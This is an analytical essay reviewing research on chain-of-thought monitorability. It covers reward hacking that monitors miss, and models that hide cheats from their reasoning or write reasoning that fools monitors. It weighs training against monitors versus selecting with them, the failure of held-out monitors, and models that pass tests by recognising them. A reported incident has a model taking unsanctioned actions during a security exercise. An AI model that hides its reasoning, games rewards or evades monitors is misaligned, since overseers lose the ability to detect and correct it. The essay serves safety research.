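A language model writes its reasoning and its answer with the same parameters, as one sequence of words. In a common training method, which Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, also used, the model makes a group of attempts at each task. If attempt i earns the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

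Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (average reward of the group)

The algorithm makes every word in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. This includes the words of the reasoning, even if the reward depends only on the answer.

Suppose the coding agent cheats in every attempt, and a check on its final message subtracts 1 from the reward if the message reveals the cheat. In half the attempts, the agent plans the cheat openly in its reasoning, and 60% of its messages reveal it. In the other half, the reasoning doesn't mention the cheat, and only 20% of the messages reveal it. The average penalty is 0.6 after open planning and 0.2 otherwise, so the average advantages (reward minus the overall average) are −0.2 and +0.2. Training therefore makes open planning rarer, although the check never reads the reasoning. Learning to leave cheats out of its messages may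 also directly teach the model to leave them out of its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both.

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) reported spillover of this kind in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. Yan and Hewitt say it happens because one model produces both the graded output and the chain of thought. Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) found that the effect can extend beyond the training tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Learned from Output Supervision Can Generalise to Unseen Tasks*. If so, a developer who penalises suspicious outputs on a few tasks may make the model's reasoning less informative on others.

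Guan and colleagues also describe the boundary between answer and reasoning as "porous". While monitoring OpenAI's large training runs, they found a few cases in which the model's final response contained text that seemed designed to fool a reward model and that also fooled their monitors. Rewarding outputs can therefore also lead to outputs that mislead the monitor reading them.

### Training on a flawed reward

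This kind of spillover starts with a reward that penalises visible signs of misbehaviour in the answer. Yan and Hewitt tested whether a monitor can fail without such a penalty, when the reward favours the wrong thing. They trained pairs of models from the same starting model, rewarding one model in each pair, the control, for doing what the prompt asked and the other for something else.

| Task | What the prompt asked for | What the flawed reward favoured |
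|---|---|---|
| Length | An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit |
| Judging | Fair scores for two answers that people had rated equally good | About 0.9 for the answer labelled as Gemini's and 0.1 for Claude's |
| Coding | A program that passes all ten tests | A program that passes at least one test and fails at least one |

Yan and Hewitt gave both models in a pair identical prompts, so their monitor could not use a shortcut that can work in many other tests of monitorability. In those tests, researchers cause the misbehaviour by adding a hint to the prompt, and a monitor can do well just by noticing that the reasoning mentions the hint. Yan and Hewitt's monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, saw the task, its stated purpose and the chain of thought, but not the answer.

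They ran each experiment three times on each of three open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano. The figures here and below are averages over the three models. The control models hacked in 5% of their answers, and the models trained on flawed rewards hacked in 87%. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking answers. The last column below shows how well the monitor identified which reward a model had trained on, measured by g-mean squared. A coin toss would score 0.25.

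| Task | Hacking with true reward | Hacking with flawed reward | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.32 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.17 |

The models mostly reasoned about their prompts. On the length task, a model could reason about how to stay within the word limit and then write three times as many words as it allowed. On the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer. On the coding task, the two gpt-oss models sometimes drafted the program in their reasoning, which let the monitor check it, but in other runs their reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Training made the rewarded answers more likely whether or not the reasoning explained them, so the models could learn to give those answers without working out what the reward favoured.

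Using GPT-5.6 Luna instead of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.17, but hardly helped on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias. The reasoning was more informative on the length task. When Yan and Hewitt gave it to the starting models, which had never trained on the task, between 85% and 93% of the models' answers exceeded the limit, probably because the reasoning often listed many topics to cover. The monitor received the same lists but often failed to predict that the answer would be too long.

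The contradiction between prompt and reward was not the main cause. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score fell further, from 0.32 to 0.23. Only gpt-oss-120b became easier to monitor, because it listed more topics.

These flawed rewards are more perverse than most real ones. Tests that miss some bugs still reward a fully correct program, but this coding reward gave such a program nothing. The starting models also rarely hacked, so the monitor had not caught many of these hacks at any earlier stage. The experiment therefore shows that training on outputs can create misbehaviour a monitor never detects, which is a different failure from making a monitor miss misbehaviour it used to catch.

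On the mathematics and translation tasks of Anwar and colleagues, the monitor's accuracy fell during training, even without a penalty for being flagged. The models wrote what looked like honest work, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. The growing number of cheats may explain part of the fall in accuracy, but the reasoning also seems to have left things out. A language model scored the trained models' reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how completely it explained the answer. Legibility was almost 4 on all three tasks, while coverage was 0.8 for coding, 2.1 for mathematics and 1.0 for translation.

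### Evidence that output rewards can help

Guan and colleagues measured monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs at OpenAI, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose considerably at first and then stayed roughly level, except for a notable drop midway through the Codex Max run. They concluded that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully degrade monitorability at that scale, but stressed that they had studied only two runs.

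Their explanation is that a model whose reasoning is under no direct pressure has no incentive to leave things out, and may benefit from writing them down. They still expect training to eventually teach models to compress their reasoning, especially if developers penalise length.

The averages concealed declines in the score on three of the simpler tests during o3's training. On two of them the model had probably begun to write less, and on the third the behaviour had become so rare that the score was mostly noise. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for not mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability dropped on only one of 13 evaluations, and the drop was small. The topics may have come up too rarely in training for the reward to have much effect.

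*Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports gains in two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The reward depended only on whether answers were correct and properly formatted. The table shows the average rise in g-mean squared across both models and several kinds of test.

| Training tasks | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
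| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds of task | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The scores in the early column tend to be somewhat too high, because each is the best of several noisy measurements from the first 300 steps. Not every model improved, and training Qwen3-4B on science made it considerably harder to monitor on code. Instruction-following tasks, which require a model to satisfy explicit constraints, helped most consistently, even when the researchers added them after other training. Task difficulty also mattered. The smaller model's average score was 0.21 after training on hard mathematics problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones.

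Monitorability did not reliably improve with performance. In some combinations of model and subject, one rose as the other fell, so a developer cannot take rising test scores as evidence that the monitor still works.

### What pretraining contributes

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, which learned to predict text in an earlier stage called pretraining. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) studies how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning shows.

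They found that base models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing it down. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely continuations. Developers generally want to lower perplexity because a lower value means the model predicts text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this unwritten reasoning ability, and argues that leading developers should publish how the two are related in their own models. Some changes to the architecture have a similar effect.

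Wang, Pachocki and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that this control increased with model size but quickly decreased with more training after pretraining. Both findings can be true if the effect depends on the kind of training, but developers can't count on reinforcement learning to keep control low.

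Both measures are imperfect, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can hide its reasoning may have no reason to. Still, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. A developer could therefore base no rewards on the reasoning and still find that the next model's reasoning reveals less. Guan and colleagues found a partial remedy. A smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger model that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor, but it needs more computation to answer each question.

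### Which differences could reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they test misbehaviour with different causes. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* relied mainly on tests that add a hint to the prompt and check whether the reasoning reveals its influence. Training that makes a model discuss its prompt more will tend to raise scores on these tests. Yan and Hewitt's models also discussed their prompts, but their hacking was caused by the reward, so discussing the prompt gave the monitor no evidence of it.

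Measurements inside the models support this explanation. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, higher scores went with more attention to the prompt, during both reasoning and answering, and with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. The paper warns of a "false sense of monitorability", in which the reasoning looks faithful but does not determine the answer. A second test suggests that some of the gains are real. The researchers changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, the results correlated strongly with the scores from the hint tests, but the relationship was less consistent for the smaller model.

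The share of training tasks with flawed rewards probably also matters. Yan and Hewitt used a flawed reward on every task in a run and tested the monitor on the same kind of task. OpenAI's large runs presumably included many different tasks, most with reasonable rewards, and Guan and colleagues measured monitorability on a separate set of tests. If 1% of the training tasks had a flaw that was absent from those tests, the model could learn to exploit it without revealing this in its reasoning, and without lowering the average monitorability score.

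Another difference is how much reasoning the misbehaviour needs. Exceeding a word limit or favouring a label takes little planning, so the model can do it without writing anything relevant. But harder tasks do not necessarily make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, monitorability scores were lower on harder tests, possibly because the models relied on hints without mentioning them when they could not work out the answer.

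The length of a model's reasoning only partly explains how easy the model is to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that monitorability generally rose and fell with length during training. But in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, raising the maximum response length in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29. In Yan and Hewitt's experiment without a stated word limit, one of the two gpt-oss models was easier to monitor because of the content of its reasoning. It scored 0.51 with chains of thought averaging 236 words, while the other scored 0.14 with an average of 250.

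An experiment could test these explanations by varying the share of flawed tasks in a large mixed run and measuring how well the monitor does on both those tasks and ordinary hints. Until then, an overseer who wants to know whether a monitor can detect reward hacking should test it on hacks the model learned from its own rewards, because a good score on hints is weak evidence that the monitor will detect them.

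### Putting the reward into the prompt

Since models tend to discuss their prompts, Yan and Hewitt tried putting a description of the reward there. Their method does not require the developer to know the flaw in advance:

1. Train a model on the possibly flawed reward, and save its answers to 50 questions at regular intervals, together with their rewards.
2. Choose the five questions on which the rewards varied most, and ask another language model to write eight guesses at what the reward favours.
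3. Add each guess to the starting model's prompt, and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Train the starting model again, with the chosen description in half of its prompts. Reward it for producing the resulting reasoning and answers when the description is absent.

Yan and Hewitt include the description only half the time because otherwise nearly all the reasoning would mention the reward. High-scoring and low-scoring attempts would then mention it about equally often, so training would not favour attempts that mention it.

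| Task | Hacking before | Hacking after | Monitor's score before | Monitor's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The monitor now flagged 85% of hacking answers, up from 18%. One model's reasoning on the coding task now included "We need to produce buggy solution". A stricter score, which also penalises flagging a flawed-reward model's attempts that are not hacks, rose less, from 0.13 to 0.37. Some of the penalised flags on the coding task were arguably correct, because the model had tried to write a partly broken program but produced one that failed every test.

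False alarms also increased for the control models, most of all on the judging task. There, the true reward was described as favouring a tie "regardless of response quality". This was accurate because people had rated the answers equally good, but the monitor treated reasoning that repeated the description as suspicious.

The method makes hacking visible but does little to prevent it, so the developer still has to repair the reward. It also depends on a correct description. According to the description chosen for one control model on the coding task, the reward judged programs heuristically, but it actually ran tests. A flaw that affects only a few tasks might not appear among the five questions. It is unknown whether a model that has learned to reason about its reward would look harder for new flaws to exploit.

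### Rewarding informative reasoning

The information reward of Anwar and colleagues, which favours reasoning that makes the model's own answer easier to predict, doesn't need a description or a monitor. For an attempt with prompt x, reasoning zᵢ and answer oᵢ, it estimates

Iᵢ = log p(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log[average over k of p(oᵢ | zₖ, x)]

where the average covers the reasoning from 16 attempts at the same task. If the answer has a probability of 0.5 after its own reasoning and an average of 0.1 over all 16, the estimate is log 5, or about 1.6 nats. If all 16 chains of thought predict the answer equally well, the estimate is zero. A model therefore gains nothing by copying the answer into its reasoning if every attempt does the same with the same answer. The researchers divide the estimate by the length of the answer, multiply it by a constant and cap the result.

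Adding this reward to training against a monitor reduced cheating and made the reasoning more complete. Coverage was higher than with training on the task alone, rising from 0.8 to 2.6 for coding, from 2.1 to 3.3 for mathematics and from 1.0 to 2.5 for translation. The reasoning stayed almost perfectly legible.

Anwar and colleagues made the coding model that had learned to conceal its cheats easier to monitor, and they used a similar reward to do the same for two other damaged models. One had learned to compress its reasoning, and the other had been trained on synthetic documents. The reward also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without such damage.

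A model that understands this reward might try to exploit it. To test this, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on difficult science questions and told it in the prompt how the reward worked. The share of its chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice was 4% under the standard prompt, 55% with a general explanation of the reward, and 26% with a detailed explanation that included ways to cheat. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of cases. The researchers saw no meaningful difference in the information estimate, although it was about a quarter higher with the general explanation, at 0.064 against 0.051.

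More capable models might find better strategies, such as a private code. The reward also concerns only information about the output, so it may not encourage a model to disclose something that leaves the output unchanged, such as whether it thinks it is being tested.

### Training models to acknowledge influences

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to acknowledge what had influenced them. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in an added influence, such as a suggested answer, new evidence, or a reason to deceive or deliberately answer badly. They then compared three methods.

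In the first, a copy of the model receives extra instructions to explain how it uses or rejects the influence, and the model learns to imitate the resulting text without seeing those instructions. In the second, the model writes its own reasoning, and the copy with extra instructions shows it which words would have been more likely. The third is reinforcement learning with this reward:

| | Reasoning attributes the behaviour to the influence | Reasoning does not |
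|---|---|---|
| Answer shows the behaviour | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not | −2 | 0 |

Fu and colleagues tested three models with three monitors each. One difficulty is that a model may give the suggested answer even without the suggestion, so nobody can tell for each case whether the influence caused it. Suppose a model gives that answer 80% of the time with the suggestion and 20% without it. At least (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8, or 75%, of those answers are then due to the suggestion. If the monitor flags 60% of them, the share of truly influenced answers it catches could be as high as

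0.6/0.75 = 0.80

or as low as

(0.6 + 0.75 − 1)/0.75 ≈ 0.47

The usual measure, from Guan and colleagues, uses the higher of two values. Fu and colleagues calculated a monitorability score from each value. The score based on the higher value rose in all 27 combinations of model, monitor and method, and the score based on the other rose in 26. The gains ranged from almost nothing to about 30 points on a scale of 0 to 100, with the largest for Mistral Small 3.2 after reinforcement learning. Some individual tasks became harder to monitor.

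In one example, the prompt was a request for the main selling point of a VPN app that was marketed as private but collected its users' data. It included a warning that not advertising privacy could hurt the product manager's chance of promotion. The original model wrote that it must refuse to deceive, then recommended advertising privacy anyway. The three monitors recognised the influence of this pressure in one of 12 judgements. After each kind of training, the models still recommended advertising privacy, but their reasoning connected the recommendation to the pressure, and the monitors recognised the influence in all 12 judgements.

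The reward could even encourage such behaviour. Suppose a model discloses a fraction d of its deceptions. Its average reward for deceiving is

4d − 2(1 − d) = 6d − 2

An honest answer that ignores the pressure receives a reward of 0, so deception receives a higher reward whenever d exceeds one third. The monitorability scores would not show an increase in deception, so a developer using this reward would have to separately measure how often the model deceives.

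Fu and colleagues did not test whether the gains persist when a model is told to hide its reasons or avoid detection. Every influence in their training was in the prompt, so it is unclear whether their methods would help with hacks like those in Yan and Hewitt, where the influence is a reward the model is never shown.

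## Using a monitor to select models or to train them

A developer can use a monitor to test a finished model, and discard the model if it fails, without putting the monitor's verdicts into the reward. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that this is very different from training against the monitor, although both favour models that pass. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026) summarises the calculation he used.

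### MacDermott's calculation

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, meaning one that does what its developers intend, and 10% of the ideas work. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 ideas, 10 would produce aligned models, of which 9 would pass. The other 90 would produce misaligned models, of which 9 would also pass. If the developer tries ideas at random until a model passes, the chance of getting an aligned one is 50%. Since 18 models in 100 pass, the developer will need between five and six training runs on average.

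The developer could instead penalise the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that a small change to the parameters of any model that fails would make it pass without changing whether it is aligned. Training would then probably find that change, so every model would pass and the share of aligned models would stay at 10%. This figure depends on the path that training takes, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions alone.

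Bayes' rule covers both cases:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

With selection, the odds that a model that passes the test is aligned are 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or even. After training against the test, all models pass, whether aligned or not, so the odds stay at 1/9. But training can also change the odds before the test. If the penalty made half of the ideas produce aligned models, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting one in a single run, even though the test would be worthless. Training against the test is therefore better than selection if it improves the models more than it degrades the test.

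### When selection works less well

The 50% figure also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance is 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1.2%. If every misaligned model has an independent 10% chance of passing, a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass whether or not the ideas work. The overall chance that the passing model is aligned is therefore 10%, no better than with training against the test.

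Real training ideas are probably partly correlated, because they come from researchers who share theories and methods. A developer can use this correlation by treating each failure as evidence against similar ideas, instead of picking the next idea at random.

Selection also helps little when the test is weak and few models are aligned. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%. Several tests with independent errors would help. In MacDermott's example, a second test as good as the first would raise the chance from 50% to 90%.

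If developers repeat selection often enough, it becomes a form of training. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares the process to natural selection. Each round removes the bad behaviour that the monitor catches, and further training produces new bad behaviour. Over many rounds, the bad behaviour that the monitor misses survives.

The strength of this effect depends on how many candidates the developer compares and whether later models inherit from the survivors. Suppose one training run in a million happens to produce a misaligned model that reliably passes the test. Choosing among ten independent runs can raise the chance of getting one to at most one in 100,000. But if each generation consists of ten variants of the previous survivor, the chance can grow up to tenfold per generation, and six generations could be enough to make such models common. Reinforcement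 learning applies many more verdicts. In the coding experiments of Wong and colleagues, each run scored 256 attempts at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in total.

Wong and colleagues also tested *screening*, in which the developer drops flagged attempts from the training data without penalising them. The model still learns from the remaining attempts, including any cheats the monitor missed. When the monitor was a probe, screening prevented the model from learning to represent its cheats in a way that lowered the probe's score, but some models still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening did not help when the monitor was a language model.

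### Choosing the training and the test together

Suppose that 10% of a developer's finished models are bad. Deploying a good model is worth 10, deploying a bad one is worth −50, and discarding a model is worth 0. A test costs 1, catches 80% of bad models and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Deploying without a test is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

If the developer tests first and discards flagged models, 90% of the good models and 20% of the bad ones go ahead:

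0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 6.1

Now suppose that training on the test reduces the share of bad models to 8%, but the test then catches only 30% of them. It still flags 10% of good models.

| Training | Bad models | Bad models the test catches | Value without testing | Value with testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test kept out of training | 10% | 80% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Trained on the test | 8% | 30% | 5.2 | 4.5 |
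| Trained on the test, if detection were unaffected | 8% | 80% | 5.2 | 6.5 |

After training on the test, the best remaining choice is to deploy without testing, because the test rejects too many good models for the few bad ones it catches. That choice is worth 5.2, less than 6.1, so the developer is worse off even though training produced better models.

A developer who designed the test and the training separately could easily miss this. If they assumed that the test would still catch 80% of bad models after training, they would expect training to raise the value from 6.1 to 6.5. They would then train on the test, keep using it, and get a value of only 4.5.

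To see how much training would have to improve the models, let b be the share of bad models after training. Deploying without a test is worth 10 − 60b, and testing first is worth 8 − 44b if the test catches 30%. Testing is the better of the two only when b is above 12.5%. Training on the test therefore pays only if

10 − 60b > 6.1

which means that b must be below 6.5%. The threshold depends on the stakes. If a bad model did four times as much harm, at −200, b would have to fall below about 3.3%. If training reduced b only to 8%, it could still pay in the original example, but the test would have to keep catching more than about 70% of bad models.

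The developer could also test first and train afterwards. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes testing the model as it was before training on the test, and trusting the new version no more than the old one. Suppose the developer discards the models that fail, then trains the rest on the test and turns a fifth of the remaining bad models into good ones. This is worth about 6.3, slightly more than testing alone. However, the bad models that passed may be the ones this training doesn't improve, and testing the old version can't detect problems that arise later.

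Repairing the monitor after training may not be enough. When Anwar and colleagues retrained a model that concealed its cheats, one version of their method raised the share of cheats caught from 1.4% to 54.5%, but it also raised the false alarm rate fivefold, to 20.1%. With those rates and 8% of models bad, testing would be worth 4.5 in the example, still less than the 5.2 from deploying without a test.

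### Whether to forbid training on monitors

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on any technique for analysing that method. His reason is that developers use these techniques to detect misbehaviour, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2022, writing, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He reasoned that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

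Mowshowitz thinks that keeping the monitor out of the reward is the easy part. In his view, any use of the monitor's findings that affects the current model or a later one adds some pressure, even repairing a task after the monitor reveals a flaw in it. By this standard, discarding a model that fails a test also weakens the monitor a little. But he advises using this pressure "wisely", so he seems to think it should be applied sparingly.

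*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts that John Wentworth, another critic, objects even to training against detectors of bad outputs, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. If he is right, Mowshowitz's rule permits some training that it should forbid.

Neel Nanda (2026), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the rule may forbid too much. Training always rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he thinks it is an open empirical question whether measures based on activations are worse than those based on outputs. Activations might reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaves well only when it believes someone is checking. He wants researchers to investigate this, but does not claim that developers should already train their leading models using activations. He also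 doubts that current interpretability tools are reliable enough to serve as a final test, so developers may have less to lose by training on them.

Bronson Schoen replied that developers need to keep a monitor they haven't used in training. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought, and if that fails, the activations. If they train on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no other monitor to fall back on. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Nanda answered that activations support many different tools, and that some may keep working when others fail.

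Steven Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky about language models, but his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) defends research on a different design, modelled on the human brain. He argues that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Believing that a distant friend is suffering can trigger an innate negative reward, so the reward depends on reading a belief. But that reward changes only what the person wants, while prediction errors change what the person believes. Learning therefore cannot directly alter the belief to make it escape detection.

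Byrnes later added that this protection is incomplete. If the system happens to form a deceptive plan that the detector misses, the reward can make it choose that plan more often. Language models also have no known division between beliefs and desires, so his proposal would require a new kind of model or a way to create the division during training.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes a position between these, proposing that developers train on some monitors and keep others for evaluation. One of its main pieces of evidence is an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code without being caught. When training used only a monitor that read the final code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. When training used only a monitor that also read the reasoning, the model wrote reasoning that led the monitor to judge the flaw harmless.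 When training used both, the model could no longer use its reasoning to insert flaws more successfully without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning. This suggests that several different monitors can be much harder to fool than one, though the evidence is a single experiment on an older model.

The post also argues that a penalty is one of the worst ways to respond to a detected cheat. A developer could instead repair the task that allowed it, or have a language model describe the general fault and then train the model that cheated on a principle that rules it out. Such training might also discourage versions of the cheat that the monitor would miss.

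Some rewards on the chain of thought may be harmless. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that training reduces monitorability when the reward on the chain of thought conflicts with the reward on the output, has no effect when the two are unrelated, and improves it when they agree. The two conflict, for example, if cheating earns a high reward but mentioning it in the chain of thought earns a penalty. A reward for writing clearly probably doesn't conflict with most tasks. The team confirmed experimentally that conflicting rewards reduce monitorability, and also found that such rewards are difficult to optimise.

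### The monitorability tax

Keeping a monitor out of training means giving up any improvement that training against it would have brought. Baker and colleagues call this loss a *monitorability tax*. In their experiment, leaving the monitor out would have meant losing the early rise in genuine solutions.

The deployment example shows how large a tax is worth paying. Suppose that training on the test also makes good models more useful, raising their value from 10 to 10 + g. Deploying without a test is then worth

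0.92 × (10 + g) − 0.08 × 50 = 5.2 + 0.92g

This exceeds 6.1 only if g is more than about 0.98. The developer should therefore keep the test out of training unless doing so would reduce the value of a good model by nearly 10%.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the same term for the small loss of capability when a developer replaces a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor. To measure it, Guan and colleagues trained a series of models with pretraining computation that varied by a factor of 100, then compared models of equal ability. They trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. They also did not count the extra time a user would wait.

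Developers can limit some of these burdens by taking them on only when necessary. Guan and colleagues found that asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind its replies improved monitorability. A developer could reserve this for answers that already seem suspicious.

Whether a company will accept the tax depends partly on who bears the harm from a bad model. Suppose the company bears only 20 of the 50 units of harm. To the company, testing before deploying is worth 6.7, and training on the test and then deploying without a test is worth 7.6. The company would choose the second, although the first is better when all the harm is counted. Mowshowitz similarly calls safe AI a public good that companies will tend to underinvest in. But he also thinks they have good selfish reasons to accept the tax, since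 customers will value a model they can trust.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers consider giving up a slight gain in capability if it would make the chain of thought much less legible. It also does not recommend that companies publish their models' internal reasoning, because publication could pressure them to train that reasoning to look presentable. But it does not treat the recommendation against such training as absolute. It accepts that future research might favour process supervision, which rewards individual steps of reasoning, even if this makes models harder to monitor.

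### Whether held-out monitors fail too

A *held-out monitor* is one whose judgements are never used to train the model it judges. In the deployment example, suppose the developer has a second test with the same price and error rates as the first. Using both tests for selection adds nothing, even if their errors are independent. So few bad models pass the first test that the second would lose about as much value by rejecting good models as it would save by catching bad ones, before counting its price. But if the developer trains on the first test and keeps the second for selection, the result could be worth 6.5 instead of 6.1.

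This gain holds only if the second test keeps catching more than about 70% of bad models. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (July 2026) describes two ways the test could fall below that rate. The two monitors may have the same blind spots, or training against one may degrade both.

Shared blind spots matter even if training does not change how either monitor responds to any given kind of model. Suppose each test misses 20% of bad models, and the only bad models left after training on the first are those it misses. If the errors are independent, the second test catches 80% of them. If the second test also misses half of the models that the first misses, it catches only 50%. With 8% bad models, selection is then worth about 5.3, and the developer would have done better to keep both tests out of training.

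The available evidence suggests that similar monitors often fail together. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, judges kept out of training lost accuracy along with the judge used in the reward. All the judges received the same prompt, which may have made them unusually similar, but a developer can't assume that a judge from a different company will be independent.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that chain-of-thought monitors are more closely related to each other than probes are. If training moves the reasoning about a cheat out of the text and into the activations, no monitor that reads only the text can find it. With probes, the developer can hold out some that use different layers or training data, or train a new one at the end of training.

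An experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, reviewed in the post, supports training a new probe. They trained models on programming tasks that rewarded writing the expected answer into the program. General deception probes, built from other kinds of examples, had an AUROC of about 0.99 on these cheats before training and between 0.38 and 0.66 afterwards. The reward did not include any probe, so keeping a monitor out of training does not guarantee that it will keep working. A new probe trained on examples of this cheat had an AUROC of 1.00. But building such a probe requires labelled examples, so the developer must already know about the cheat.

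Training with a direct penalty calculates how to change the activations to lower a probe's score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses the score only to affect which attempts the model learns from. This may be why only the direct penalty stopped Ustaomeroglu and Qu's training monitors from firing. One commenter on Nanda's essay nevertheless expects reinforcement learning to do wider damage, because a direct penalty may teach the model to evade only one particular probe, while evasion learned through rewards may also work against others. Checking this would require testing monitors that were not used in training.

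Updating the probe during training makes the probe harder to evade, but may make a replacement harder to find later. Nanda expects that a developer who trains against one fixed probe can probably build a new one that works afterwards. If the developer replaces the probe every 100 steps, the model may learn to represent its behaviour in ways that no probe of that type can read. Using a type of monitor more thoroughly in training is therefore likely to make a new monitor of the same type less useful for evaluation.

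Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests using tools that need little compute during training, when they have to run constantly, and reserving slower, more thorough ones for a single evaluation before release. The slower tools could include AI agents that investigate a model's activations over a long period. Goodfire has a commercial interest here because it develops ways to train models with interpretability tools. But it acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information. If training produced representations that violate this assumption, the tools reserved for evaluation could fail along with those used in training.

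## Testing models: exploration, caution and evaluation awareness

A monitor kept out of training still needs behaviour to assess, and many dangerous tendencies appear only in situations that rarely arise on their own. Developers therefore create such situations by running fixed sets of tests, asking auditors to provoke a model into misbehaving, or releasing it to a few users before everyone else. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing as the company's methods. Tests, audits and staged releases are all probes, meaning actions taken partly to learn. They take time and money, and they can cause harm or make later probes less informative.

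### What makes a test informative

A test is informative only if aligned and misaligned models respond to it differently. Suppose that 10% of models are misaligned and that aligned models always pass a certain test. Misaligned models also pass if they recognise it as a test, but otherwise fail 80% of the time. The table shows how informative a pass is under these assumptions.

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Misaligned models caught | Chance that a model is misaligned after passing |
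|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 40% | 6.3% |
| 96% | 3.2% | 9.7% |

In the last row, a pass hardly changes the overseer's belief. If all the tests share a feature that lets the model recognize them as tests, a hundred passes may provide little more evidence than one.

Making a test more realistic can make it harder for a model to recognise as a test, but also more dangerous, as in the incident that led UK AISI to pause its riskiest tests. In July 2026, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on so that the agents would have the same tools as a real attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

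If each run had the same independent 9-in-43 chance of this, the first such run would on average have been about the fifth, and ten runs would have had a 90% chance of including at least one. A tester who watched every run and stopped at the first unsanctioned action would probably have found the problem with much less harm, but would have known only roughly how common it was.

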